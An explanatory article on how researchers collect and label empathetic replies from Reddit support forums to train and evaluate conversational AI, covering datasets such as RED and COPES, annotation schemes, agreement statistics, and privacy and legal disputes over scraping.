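# Empathetic replies from online support communities as training data for conversational AI

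## Support forums, empathy and how models learn from text

Online support communities are forums where people write about grief, illness, abuse or suicidal thoughts and strangers reply. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have collected millions of these exchanges, many of them from Reddit, a website made up of thousands of user-run forums. Some want to know how people put support into words, and others want to train AI systems to write it. Both groups have to define what counts as a supportive reply, and their definitions vary.

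This section uses an invented example to explain most of its terms. A woman writes on a grief forum that her father died in March. She went back to work after a week and everyone tells her how well she is coping, but she only went back because the house is so quiet. She still has a voicemail from him that she can neither play nor delete. One stranger replies, "I'm so sorry for your loss. Stay strong." A second writes, "I lost my mum two years ago. I kept her number in my phone for a year and cried in the car most mornings." A third writes, "So people keep praising you for coping, when really work is just the one place that isn't quiet. That must be a lonely thing to get compliments for."

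The woman is the *seeker*. The strangers are *peer supporters*, forum members who reply without any training. Her post and any one reply form a *post-reply pair*, the basic unit of most of the datasets. All the replies are *condolences*, a word that language researchers don't limit to bereavement. *Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities* (Zhou and Jurgens, 2020) uses it for replies to many kinds of distress, whether trite or thoughtful.

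"Sorry for your loss" is a *stock phrase* that anyone could paste under almost any post about a death without reading past the first line. Zhou and Jurgens suggest that people use such formulas because relating to another person's distress takes effort. The reply about the mother's number is a *self-disclosure*. Its writer has clearly read the post, because the phone number echoes the voicemail, but the seeker has to draw the parallel herself. The reply about work picks out something particular to this seeker, the gap between what people praise and why she did it, and restates it to her.

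That last reply is the clearest case of empathy here. Psychologists commonly divide empathy into *emotional empathy*, feeling something in response to another person's feeling, and *cognitive empathy*, understanding how things look from the other person's perspective. *Sympathy* is sorrow or concern for someone, and it requires less than empathy does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a detached recognition that somebody is suffering may be enough for sympathy.

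Researchers disagree about whether sympathy is a form of empathy. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) class it as emotional empathy, along with compassion and tenderness. Whether "I'm so sorry for your loss" counts as empathy therefore depends on the definition used. They also sorted 48 papers by how they defined empathy and found that 28 gave a vague definition or none, including some that used "sympathy" and "empathy" interchangeably. Readers who see a claim that a model is "more empathetic" therefore need to know what the researchers measured.

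A second complication is that nobody can check what the writer of a forum reply felt. The person who typed "stay strong" may have been in tears, and the person who wrote so carefully about work may have felt very little. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) therefore studied *expressed empathy*, the understanding or shared feeling that a reader can find in the reply itself. *Perceived empathy* is how understood the seeker reports feeling, which can differ from both. The woman might find the remark about compliments presumptuous but take comfort from the stranger with the phone number.

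Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect seekers' own ratings, which are hard to get in such a sensitive setting and carry ethical risks. They point instead to psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy is associated with good outcomes. This is a reasonable fallback, though evidence from therapy may not apply to comments from strangers.

### How a Reddit support community works

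Reddit opened in June 2005 as a place to share links and vote on them. It grew into what *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* describes as a "forum of forums", because any user could start a *subreddit*, a forum on one topic with its own moderators. Support subreddits include r/depression, r/GriefSupport and r/SuicideWatch. A member publishes a post, and others comment on it and on each other's comments, so the thread branches. A post-reply pair is one post and one reply taken from such a thread.

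Members write under pseudonyms, and some open a throwaway account, which they typically use once, so that nobody can connect the post with their other posts. Saha, Ernala and colleagues, in *Understanding Moderation in Online Mental Health Communities*, interviewed 19 moderators of Reddit mental health communities in 2017, and their answers suggested that pseudonyms and throwaways helped people to speak candidly. *When Sounds Hurt and Voices Aren't Heard* (2026) found that anonymity also protected the credibility of people with misophonia, a condition in which everyday sounds cause acute distress, because they could describe their experience without anyone judging it by who they were offline. But anonymity also means that nobody can send help. CNN's *What it's like to moderate Reddit's Suicide Watch* (2016) pointed out that r/SuicideWatch, unlike a hotline, has no emergency service behind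 it, because the volunteers don't know who or where a poster is.

Readers can vote any comment up or down, and the highest-scoring comments appear first by default, according to *What Is Reddit?*. Bystanders therefore have much influence over which reply the next visitor reads. It is harder to tell what the seeker thought, because Reddit does not publish whether the seeker liked a given reply, as Sharma and colleagues note. Downvotes can also hurt. The title of Slate's *Please Do Not Downvote Anyone Who's Asked for Help* (2015) comes from a message that appeared on r/SuicideWatch whenever a reader moved the cursor towards the downvote button.

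Volunteer moderators write and enforce each subreddit's rules, some of which directly affect what a dataset will contain. In 2017 r/depression had about 178,000 members and 11 moderators, and its guidelines stated that encouragement does not help "unless it integrates real, personal understanding" of the poster's feelings and situation, a standard that "Stay strong" would not meet. In 2015 r/SuicideWatch forbade repliers to use "tough love", call suicide selfish, preach religion, recommend particular drugs or therapies, or spam the forum with generic uplifting comments. A year later, CNN also listed "it gets better" promises among the forbidden replies. A moderator called Laura, who was also a hotline volunteer, told Slate that most members of the public have the best intentions but "pretty much do everything wrong, all the time".

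When researchers download a subreddit, they get the posts and comments its moderators left up, and moderation standards differ between forums. University of Colorado Boulder's *After suicide more loved ones are seeking support online* (2024) described r/SuicideBereavement as a forum with few guardrails, whose moderators needed no mental health training. Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit has tested an optional moderation tool in more than 700 communities. The tool uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a rule, and moderators can let it remove the text automatically. Where they do, a language model helps select the human replies that later models train on.

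People who seek help on support forums often give it at other times. Slate cites a 2010 study by University of Alberta psychologists, which found that many people who came to a message board for suicidal adolescents asking for help went on to give it. This is part of the forums' appeal. A 28-year-old man from Ohio told the magazine that professionals seemed to be reading him a script, whereas a stranger on the forum had at least chosen to be there.

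### Why researchers turned to forums

Counselling transcripts, a seemingly obvious source for studying support, are confidential, and clients speak freely to counsellors on that understanding. Researchers who wanted data they could share had to find conversations elsewhere or pay people to have them.

For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 US crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to create EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations. One worker picked one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "devastated", and described a time they had felt that way. They then told the story to a second worker, who replied without seeing the word or the description. To keep the emotions balanced, the researchers steered workers towards the words chosen least often. Conversations averaged just over four messages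 of about fifteen words each.

The team avoided social media because people who post in public perform for an audience of unknown size and save more of their intense and negative feelings for private channels. The researchers also worried that models trained on internet talk would pick up its callousness. Their own models were nonetheless first trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, and human judges did not find them very empathetic until further training on the new dialogues improved them. But the paid conversations still contained formulaic replies. When the speaker's emotion was "sad" or "devastated", the listeners' most-used content words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear".

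In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), Liu, Zheng and colleagues set out to collect longer conversations with trained supporters. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Before writing each message, a supporter had to pick a strategy, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or disclosing something similar. The resulting dataset, ESConv, holds 1,053 conversations of about thirty messages each. Three quarters of them concerned a problem the help-seeker had at the time, although the setting was artificial. The team started with 2,472 conversations and discarded more than half, using criteria that included whether the help-seeker's distress had fallen by the end, so ESConv deliberately favours successful conversations.

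ESConv worked as training material. When people chatted with two versions of the same chatbot, they preferred the one trained on ESConv in 73 of 100 conversations and the one without that training in 20. Both datasets remain instructive as examples of method, but they are small as sources of language, and each reflects the instructions its workers received.

Reddit already had a large amount of public text, and Sharma and colleagues could draw on 8 million post-reply pairs from 55 mental health subreddits. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) lists other advantages, including subreddits that group people by topic and norms that encourage frank disclosure. The people seeking support wrote because something was wrong, not to illustrate an emotion word. Researchers have since also used the replies to evaluate language models. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) compares support messages written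 by models with those written by Reddit peers.

Forum replies have obvious drawbacks as training data. Liu and colleagues objected that forum data consists mostly of single exchanges or very short conversations, while helping someone often takes many turns. *PeerPen* (2026), which concerns AI help for people writing such replies, warns that the presence of peer support does not guarantee effective responses. People who describe their distress in a public forum are also not writing for researchers and may still reasonably expect some privacy, so Zhou and Jurgens release their data only on request.

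### From replies to models

A program needs labelled examples to learn to score empathy, so most projects begin with annotators who read replies and label them. Labelling schemes vary, but every project has to show that its annotators agree, and raw agreement is misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose nine replies in ten contain no empathy. Two annotators who each label 90% of replies "none" at random will agree on about 82% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Kappa compares two annotators at a time, while alpha handles any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. On a rating scale, alpha can also treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

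Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score sharply. Zhou and Jurgens's two annotators rated empathy from 1 to 5 and came within a point of each other on 91% of replies, but their alpha was only 0.43, partly because so many condolences were rated at the bottom of the scale. Sharma and colleagues used a different scheme and reported an average kappa of 0.69. Neither number measures whether the labels are right, since two annotators can misread a reply in the same way.

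An *empathy classifier* is a model trained on such labels to score a post-reply pair, for instance as "none", "weak" or "strong". It does not write replies. It is useful for scoring large numbers of exchanges. Sharma and colleagues had people label about 10,000 pairs, trained a classifier that matched the human label roughly eight times in ten, and ran it over 235,000 more exchanges. The classifier estimates the label an annotator would have given and does not take the seeker's opinion into account.

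*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing language model to write replies, using example replies paired with the post or conversation that came before each one. Training adjusts the model so that the words of the actual reply become more probable given the post. Rashkin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained models this way. The method does not distinguish better examples from worse ones. If the training data includes the grieving woman's whole thread, training treats both "Stay strong" and the reply about work as correct answers to her post.

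*Preference training* adds a comparison between replies. Each training example is a post with two replies, one of them marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to write the better reply and less likely to write the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The result is again a model that writes replies, but which replies count as better depends on who or what marked them. That might be a paid annotator, an empathy classifier or Reddit users voting, and the three might not choose the same reply for the woman with the voicemail.

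All of these methods use text that peer supporters wrote. That text contains some of what made the replies to her useful, such as the wording and the choice of which detail to take up, but not all of it. The stranger who kept a number for a year had lost a mother, and a model trained on that reply can reproduce the sentence without having experienced the loss. Which parts of good support can a model learn from replies like these?

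## Finding distress and supportive replies on Reddit

Reddit doesn't label posts as distressed or replies as supportive, so researchers who want pairs of the two must either search the whole site for signs of distress or collect posts and replies from a few support forums. Searching the whole site can find someone who mentions a parent's death in a thread about football. Using support forums is much simpler but misses everyone who wrote elsewhere.

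### Searching the whole site

Zhou and Jurgens wanted to find distress of every kind, but no standard dataset existed for training a classifier to do this. They therefore used *distant supervision*, which means labelling data automatically by a rule of thumb instead of having people read it. Their rule was based on stock phrases in replies. If somebody answers a comment with "sorry for your loss", the comment probably described a loss.

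The researchers started with a set of typical supportive phrases. They then looked at other replies to the comments that had drawn those phrases and added recurring wordings. The final list has 21 entries. Many are standard condolences, such as "my deepest condolences" and "there are no words". Others are less obvious, including "take care of yourself", "made me tear up" and "you dodged a bullet", which people say when a bad relationship ends.

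To get examples of distress, they took the Reddit comments from 2017 that had at least one reply containing a listed phrase. They added about as many randomly chosen comments without such a reply, from the same subreddits and months. Without this matching, a classifier could score well just by learning the vocabulary of grief forums or the news of a particular week. The two groups totaled 229,204 comments, of which 112,265 counted as distress.

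To find examples of condolence, the researchers looked for comments from 2016 that had drawn a stock phrase and took one *different* reply to each, assuming that distress attracts more than one condolence. Training on the replies that contained the stock phrases would have taught the classifier little beyond the list. If the woman with her father's voicemail had told her story in a comment, "I'm so sorry for your loss" would have triggered the rule, and either the reply about the mother's phone number or the one about work would have gone into the training data. For contrast, the researchers used replies to other comments under the same post that had drawn no stock phrase. This gave them about 862,000 replies, half of them counted as condolences.

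The better of their two classifiers used BERT, an early language model. It scored an F1 of 0.705 for distress and 0.831 for condolence, where random guessing would get 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are flagged correctly with the share of all true cases that the classifier finds. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.617 and 0.815, so vocabulary alone identifies condolence nearly as well as BERT does.

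Nobody had checked the training labels by hand, so these scores measure agreement with the rule of thumb. An F1 of 0.705 measures how well the classifier predicts which comments drew a stock condolence, and these are only roughly the comments that express distress. A comment describing years of abuse could be labelled as showing no distress if nobody replied to it. The seed phrases therefore favour the kinds of distress that people usually answer with a stock phrase, above all death.

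The researchers kept only comments to which a classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9, because a manual check suggested that the results were good enough at that level. This high threshold excludes many false positives but also misses less obvious cases. They ran both classifiers over a random sample of comments from 2018 in the 10,000 most popular safe-for-work subreddits and obtained 11.4 million expressions of distress and 2.8 million condolences. (The introduction gives 14.1 million for distress in one place, probably with two digits swapped.) Most of these texts are short, with a median of 25 words for distress and 21 for condolence. The corpus contains only comments, so it leaves out the posts that open threads, where seekers usually tell the whole story.

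Some odd material still got through. When the researchers sorted the distress comments into 20 topics by vocabulary, two of the topics were about video games, with "killed", "died" and "lost" among the typical words. One of the condolence topics was about memes, with typical words including "press", "pay", "respects" and "alexa". These words come from running jokes that imitate condolence, which the search picked up because it began with stock phrases.

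### Taking conversations from support forums

Yeh, Welivita and Pu (2023), in *Empathetic Response Generation for Distress Support*, wanted whole conversations to train chatbots. They chose eight subreddits where people talk about distress, rather than searching for distressed posts, and collected the threads through Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. They called the dataset RED (Reddit Emotional Distress).

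RED holds 1,275,486 dialogues, about 95% of them from r/depression, r/offmychest and r/SuicideWatch. None of its eight forums is for bereavement, so the woman with the voicemail would appear in RED only if she had posted in one of those eight instead.

A Reddit thread branches, but a chatbot's conversation has two sides, so Yeh and colleagues kept only branches in which the poster and one commenter wrote to each other, and picked one at random from each thread. This gives clean turn-taking and a wide range of posts. It leaves out branches where a second supporter joined in, perhaps to correct the first, and all the other replies to the same post. Only one of the three strangers who replied to the woman would have been included, and "Stay strong" would have been as likely to be picked as the reply about work.

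The team also cleaned the text by replacing usernames with "speaker" for the seeker and "listener" for the peer supporter, replacing each number with a placeholder, and deleting links. In the cleaned text, a supporter who wrote "I lost my mum 2 years ago" still discloses the death, but not how long ago it happened.

The researchers detected profanity with a classifier trained on 200,000 samples of clean and profane text, which gives each message a probability of being profane. They set a high cut-off of 0.95 because people on these forums often express themselves aggressively without meaning any harm. When a supporter's turn went over the cut-off, they deleted it and everything after it in the dialogue. They kept seekers' profanity because it contains clues to the seeker's state of mind.

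A profanity filter removes some abuse, but supporters also swear in sympathy. Zhou and Jurgens found cursing to be a regular feature of short condolences and interpret it partly as a sign of solidarity. A filter could well remove "That's so fucked up, I'm sorry", even though it may be the friendliest reply in a thread. It would also keep unsympathetic replies that are politely worded, such as one telling the seeker to stop feeling sorry for themselves.

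RED's dialogues average 2.66 turns. Since a post and one reply make two turns, at least a third of the dialogues must end after the first reply. The average is highest for r/SuicideWatch, at 3.02. Liu and colleagues' objection that forum exchanges are too short therefore applies to RED. RED's range of subjects is hard to judge. The paper describes the dataset as covering more than 4,000 distress-related topics, but the method that produced those topics placed only about 5% of the seekers' posts in any of them.

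Collecting posts from chosen forums instead of searching for distress assumes that people who post there are distressed. That seems broadly right for RED. An emotion classifier found that about 94% of the dialogues open with a negative emotion, although it was right on only 64 of the 100 messages the team checked by hand.

The assumption is weaker for individual passages. For *Dreaddit*, Turcan and McKeown (2019) collected 187,444 posts from ten subreddits about abuse, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, money trouble and relationships. They cut some of the posts into five-sentence segments and had at least five crowdworkers judge whether the writer of each segment was stressed. Of the 3,553 segments that received a usable label, 52.3% were labeled stressed by majority vote. A distressed post can contain calm passages, so this figure doesn't show how many posters were stressed, but it does show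 that a forum's name is a poor label for an individual passage. Human labels are also imperfect. The workers' kappa was 0.47, and they agreed unanimously on 39% of the segments.

### Keeping only well-received threads

A third dataset, COPES, comes from *Aligning with Lived Experience*. It draws on a wider range of Reddit posts than RED but keeps a far smaller share of the data. The search used Pushshift data from 2011 to 2021 and covered 55 mental health subreddits, including forums for grief, miscarriage, domestic violence and psychosis.

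Their first filter required a post to contain at least one keyword. The list includes "PTSD" and "panic disorder" but also "day", "time", "go" and "this", so it can hardly have excluded many posts except very short ones. The next steps removed duplicates and posts that were deleted, taken down, not in English, unsuitable for work or written by bots. They also removed comments that had fewer than five words or that Reddit had marked as controversial or collapsed from view. A post had to have at least three remaining comments, because a later step merges several comments into one model answer. These filters left 5,536 posts.

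The team then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether each poster was asking for non-medical peer support. Human reviewers agreed with the classification on 91 of 100 posts. After the team also removed posts with missing information, 4,455 were left. For comparison, RED has more than half a million dialogues from r/depression alone, one of the 55 forums.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 excluded posts that vent or reflect without inviting a response, but people in distress often don't ask for anything. The woman on the grief forum, for example, describes her week and her voicemail without asking a question. A generous reader would count her post as an implicit request, which the COPES definition allows, but a strict reader could exclude it.

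COPES also kept only comments with a net score of at least 1, treating this as a weak sign of community approval. It is a very weak sign, because Reddit counts the writer of a new comment as having upvoted it, so a comment that nobody else voted on passes. In practice, the filter removes comments that readers voted down. Some of those are cruel or dangerous, and little is lost by removing them. Others may be unpopular but sound, such as a blunt suggestion to call a doctor in a forum that distrusts doctors.

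The three-comment minimum probably matters more. It excludes posts that drew only one long, thoughtful answer, as well as posts that drew no answers. *Aligning with Lived Experience* acknowledges that the dataset may over-represent threads that were more visible or better supported.

Researchers can justify removing deleted posts because a writer who deletes a post presumably doesn't want it read, but this also removes posts that people came to regret. Together with moderators' removals, it makes the forums look tidier than they did to members. Heavy moderation also leaves few examples of bad replies. For this reason, Jaiswal, Tabibu and Cambria (2019), in *Hang in there*, avoided specialist support forums and took posts and comments from Facebook, Instagram, tumblr and BuzzFeed instead. They still had to ask ten people to write belittling replies. COPES had a similar problem, as downvoted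 comments proved unreliable as examples of poor support.

### Which distress draws condolence

RED and COPES include only posts that received a reply, so they can show how people reply but not which posts go unanswered. *Aligning with Lived Experience* cites 2021 work by Guimarães and colleagues, who found that almost 35% of posts on health-related subreddits went unanswered. That figure covers health subreddits in general, and the rate for mental health subreddits might be higher or lower.

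Zhou and Jurgens's corpus is more useful here because their classifier can flag a comment as distressed whether or not anyone replied. The corpus contains about four expressions of distress for every condolence. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many people received comfort, because the high threshold excludes uncertain cases of both distress and condolence.

The researchers fitted two logistic regressions to about a million of the distress comments, one for whether a comment received any reply and one for whether it received condolence. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature of a comment raises or lowers the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same. The features included the topic, the emotions in the wording, the comment's length and age, and an automatic guess at the writer's gender. The models also allowed for differences between subreddits, so a result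 for pets doesn't just reflect unusually kind commenters at r/Petloss.

The coefficient for pets in the condolence model, a logistic regression, is 1.59. This means the odds of receiving condolence are nearly five times as high (*e*^1.59 ≈ 4.9) for a comment about pets as for a comparable one on the baseline topic, which seems to be a loose group of comments about nights at home. If the baseline comment had a 1% probability of receiving condolence, the comment about pets would have a probability of about 4.7%. Comments can mix topics, and the full effect would apply only to a comment entirely about pets.

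The same conversion gives these odds ratios for some of the other topics:

| Topic of the distress comment | Odds of any reply | Odds of condolence |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Pets | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Medical | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Depression | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Dating | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Politics | 2.0 | 1.0 (no clear effect) |
| Sports | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Video games | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Political topics raise a post's chance of getting a reply the most, but they have no effect on its chance of getting condolence. Replies in political threads may well be arguments. Posts about family or pets are only slightly more likely to get a reply, but much more likely to get comfort. The number of replies would therefore be a poor measure of how well a community supports its members.

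Much of the human bereavement is probably in the family topic, whose most common words include "dad", "mom" and "died", so the table doesn't show that Reddit users care more about dogs than about dead relatives. Two other topics, both labelled "death", have lower odds ratios of 1.8 and 1.6, but their typical words include "show", "favorite" and "lol", which suggests that many of those comments are about celebrities or fictional characters, or are not very serious.

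Wording mattered as well as topic. Words of sadness and fear were associated with much higher odds of receiving condolence, while angry words had no clear effect. People who express distress as anger may therefore be less likely to receive condolence than those who express sadness or fear.

Subreddits on domestic violence, abusive relationships and emotional abuse are among the twenty with the highest share of distress comments, but none of them is among the twenty with the highest share of condolence. The condolence list includes r/Petloss and two forums for photographs and stories of elderly pets. Zhou and Jurgens suggest that most people find it easier to imagine losing a pet than living with a violent partner.

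That is plausible, though the method may exaggerate the gap. Their classifier was trained to identify condolence using replies to people who had also received a stock phrase, and many of the stock phrases are about death. Comfort for a person who has left an abuser may sound more like "none of that was your fault" and be harder for the classifier to detect. The seed list does contain "do not blame yourself" and "you dodged a bullet", so the training data included some replies of this kind.

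Distress and condolence also tended to rise at different times. Distress rose around Valentine's Day and again between Thanksgiving and New Year, as earlier research on holidays would predict. Condolence mostly didn't increase in those periods. It peaked after school shootings and celebrity deaths, when many people were responding to the same event.

The uneven supply of such replies is a practical problem for training a model, because the data will include many examples of how to comfort someone whose dog has died but fewer of how to comfort someone who is afraid to go home.

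### Consent, privacy and access

None of these researchers asked the people whose posts they used for permission. Yeh and colleagues give the usual justification that the posts are public, the writers are anonymous and can delete what they wrote, and Reddit's privacy policy of October 2020 stated that third parties could access public content. The ethics board for COPES reasoned similarly and exempted the project from review because analysing old public posts without contacting anyone did not count as research on human subjects.

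Even when the law allows researchers to use posts, the people who wrote them may not expect it. Yeh and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 study of Twitter users by Fiesler and Proferes as evidence that people rarely read a site's terms and often don't realise that researchers may use what they post.

Removing usernames does not fully protect seekers, because the text itself is searchable. If a paper quoted the woman's sentence about the voicemail, a colleague who partly recognised the story could paste it into a search engine, find her account and read everything else she had written under that name. Zhou and Jurgens therefore print only paraphrased examples, as does the RED team. Turcan and McKeown reproduced posts "exactly as found", apart from removing a link to a fundraising page, and some of those posts describe trauma symptoms and an eviction.

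The teams also differ in how they share the data. Zhou and Jurgens require anyone who requests theirs to follow similar privacy practices. Yeh and colleagues put RED online for research with usernames and post identifiers anonymised, but the wording of each post is still included. The COPES team plans to release only post IDs, so other researchers will have to retrieve the text themselves. This gives seekers some control, since a deleted post can no longer be fetched from Reddit.

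A deleted Reddit post may still be in an archive, because copies made earlier don't disappear with the original. People delete posts even when no real name is attached, as the title of *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* indicates. Reddit restricted the Pushshift archive's access to the site in 2023, but the older data is still in use. COPES, a dataset from 2026, consists entirely of posts from 2021 or before.

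Reddit now sells licences to use its users' conversations. It signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and has since sued companies that it accuses of taking the data without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alleging that the company had trained on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said that it disagreed and would defend itself.

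Reddit sued Anthropic over scraping under California law, with claims that include breach of contract, trespass on Reddit's systems and unfair competition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). It did not sue for copyright infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because copyright claims are harder to prove.

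Anthropic argued that this was essentially a copyright case and moved it to federal court. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, partly because Reddit's claims concern its privacy commitments to its users. Her order did not decide the merits of the case. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with her that Reddit's user agreement allows bots to access the site but not to scrape it (copy its contents in bulk).

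Anthropic repeated the copyright argument in state court in August. Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

A second set of claims concerns copies that companies allegedly obtained without visiting Reddit's pages. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi. Mike Masnick sees the suit as a threat to more than the companies involved in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025).

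In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let the main part of the case go ahead, finding that Reddit had adequately alleged that Perplexity and SerpApi evaded technical measures protecting copyrighted content (Mealey's, 2026). But the judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were essentially complaints about copying, which federal copyright law already covers (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about the same two types of claim against Anthropic. The case against Perplexity was still pending in November 2026.

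The people who wrote the posts are not parties to these disputes between companies. Reddit argues that AI developers ignored its users' privacy, but it also sells access to those users' posts. University researchers are not the targets either, but they have relied on the same kinds of bulk collection. A team building RED today would need to check what Reddit's current agreement permits, not just cite a privacy policy from 2020. If it planned to train a model, it would also need to check whether that permission covers training.

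## How annotators label empathy in a reply

After researchers collect post-reply pairs, annotators decide which replies show empathy, and their instructions vary a lot. Zhou and Jurgens had annotators judge whether a supporter sees the situation the way the seeker does. Sharma and colleagues had them look for particular ways of expressing empathy. Welivita and Pu (2022), in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, hired trained counsellors to label what each sentence of a reply does, such as asking, advising or disclosing. All of these projects labelled replies from Reddit, but the same reply can do well under one scheme and badly under another.

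### Seeing the situation as the seeker does

Zhou and Jurgens base their definition of empathy on *appraisal theory*, which holds that what people feel about an event depends on how they judge it. Under this definition, a supporter shows empathy by judging the seeker's situation as the seeker does. The annotators compared the supporter's and seeker's judgments on six dimensions: how pleasant the situation is, how much effort dealing with it will take, how much control anyone has over it, who is responsible for it, how much attention it takes up, and how certain one can be about what is happening or will happen next.

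The woman with her father's voicemail struggles to get through the day, while everyone around her thinks she is managing easily. The stranger who wrote that work is "just the one place that isn't quiet" has understood this. Someone could write "Stay strong" to almost anyone, however that person saw their situation.

The annotators considered all six dimensions together and gave each reply a single score from 1 to 5, so a 3 doesn't show which parts of the seeker's view the supporter shared. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) rated empathy datasets on how detailed their definitions are and how directly their labels reflect those definitions. The appraisal dataset got 5 out of 5 for its definition and 2 out of 5 for its labels. Jurgens is an author of both papers.

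Two annotators did all the labelling. They first chose 1,000 distress comments that made sense on their own, without seeing the replies. The researchers had sampled a higher proportion of long replies than Reddit normally has, because short ones tend to be trite. Before labelling the real data, the annotators did five practice rounds of 100 replies and discussed every disagreement. Their agreement (alpha) was about 0.6 in the last two rounds.

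Alpha fell to 0.359 on the full set. The annotators then discussed the 25 pairs on which they were three or more points apart and changed their ratings, which raised alpha to 0.431. They attributed most of these gaps to slips and misreadings. Alpha for ratings like these normally squares the gap between annotators, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. This is why changes to 2.5% of the replies could raise alpha so much.

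Although 91.2% of the final ratings were within one point of each other, this is weak evidence of agreement. Lahnala and colleagues report an average rating of 1.54 and a median of 1.5. An annotator who gave every reply a 2 without reading any of them would be within one point of a colleague who gave 1, 2 or 3, and nearly all the ratings fall in that range.

### How rare labels lower kappa

Zhou and Jurgens attribute the low alpha to this pile-up at the bottom of the scale. The effect is easier to see with kappa and just two labels, "empathy" and "none". Suppose two annotators label 100 replies and agree on 92 of them. Kappa still depends on how common empathy is:

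| | Both say "none" | Both say "empathy" | Disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 92 replies "none" | 88 | 4 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.46 |
| Each marks 50 replies "none" | 46 | 46 | 8 | 50% | 0.84 |

When empathy is rare, two people who label at random in those proportions will both say "none" on 0.92 × 0.92 of the replies and both say "empathy" on 0.08 × 0.08, which adds up to 85.3%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

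(0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

With equally common labels, the same 92 agreements give (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

The lower kappa reflects a real difference in how well the annotators agreed on which replies were empathetic. In the first row, each annotator labeled eight replies as empathetic, but they agreed on only four. In the second row, each labeled 50, and they agreed on 46. The first pair's labels are therefore less reliable for finding empathetic replies.

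Skew also can't easily explain why the two appraisal annotators agreed so much less on the full set than in the practice rounds. The practice ratings were skewed too, unless those rounds contained far more empathetic replies. Perhaps the annotators' ratings diverged because they no longer compared notes after every hundred replies.

The task itself is also hard because an annotator has to work out how the seeker judges the situation, then how the supporter judges it, from a few dozen words by each. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), which studies how to label appraisals in text, warns that a description of an event may not be enough for an outsider to label how the person involved appraised it. Ideally, that person would provide the label, but this is rarely possible on an anonymous forum.

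### Three ways of expressing empathy

Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to develop EPITOME, which adapts empathy scales from face-to-face therapy to written replies. Annotators look for *emotional reactions* (the supporter's warmth, compassion or concern), *interpretations* (signs that the supporter understands the seeker's feelings and experiences) and *explorations* (attempts to find out more about those feelings and experiences). They mark each as absent, weak or strong. The examples below are all replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack, and the counts are for the 3,081 labelled pairs from Reddit.

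| | Weak example | Strong example | Absent | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 2,034 | 899 | 148 |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 2,600 | 104 | 377 |

Annotators rarely used the middle label for interpretations and explorations. When they saw an interpretation, they nearly always labeled it strong, so in practice they were answering a yes-or-no question.

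Some of the rules are debatable. "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction because it hints at concern, although the moderators of r/SuicideWatch have forbidden very similar promises. A reply in which the supporter describes a similar experience of their own counts as a strong interpretation. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", gets no credit for empathy, the same score as a reply that only gives facts or insults the seeker.

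The full dataset has 10,143 pairs, of which 7,062 come from TalkLife, an online peer support network. Eight crowdworkers labelled the pairs after more training than such work usually involves. They practised on ten examples with automatic feedback, discussed the instructions with the researchers by phone, and then labelled 20 pairs that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers then dropped two workers and spot-checked the rest at least twice. The workers also highlighted the words that justified each label, so others can see why a reply got its score.

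Every two workers had more than 50 posts in common, and the average kappa between workers on those shared posts was 0.6865. Each item in the final dataset has a label from only one person. The average also covers all three questions, so agreement could be good on one and poor on another.

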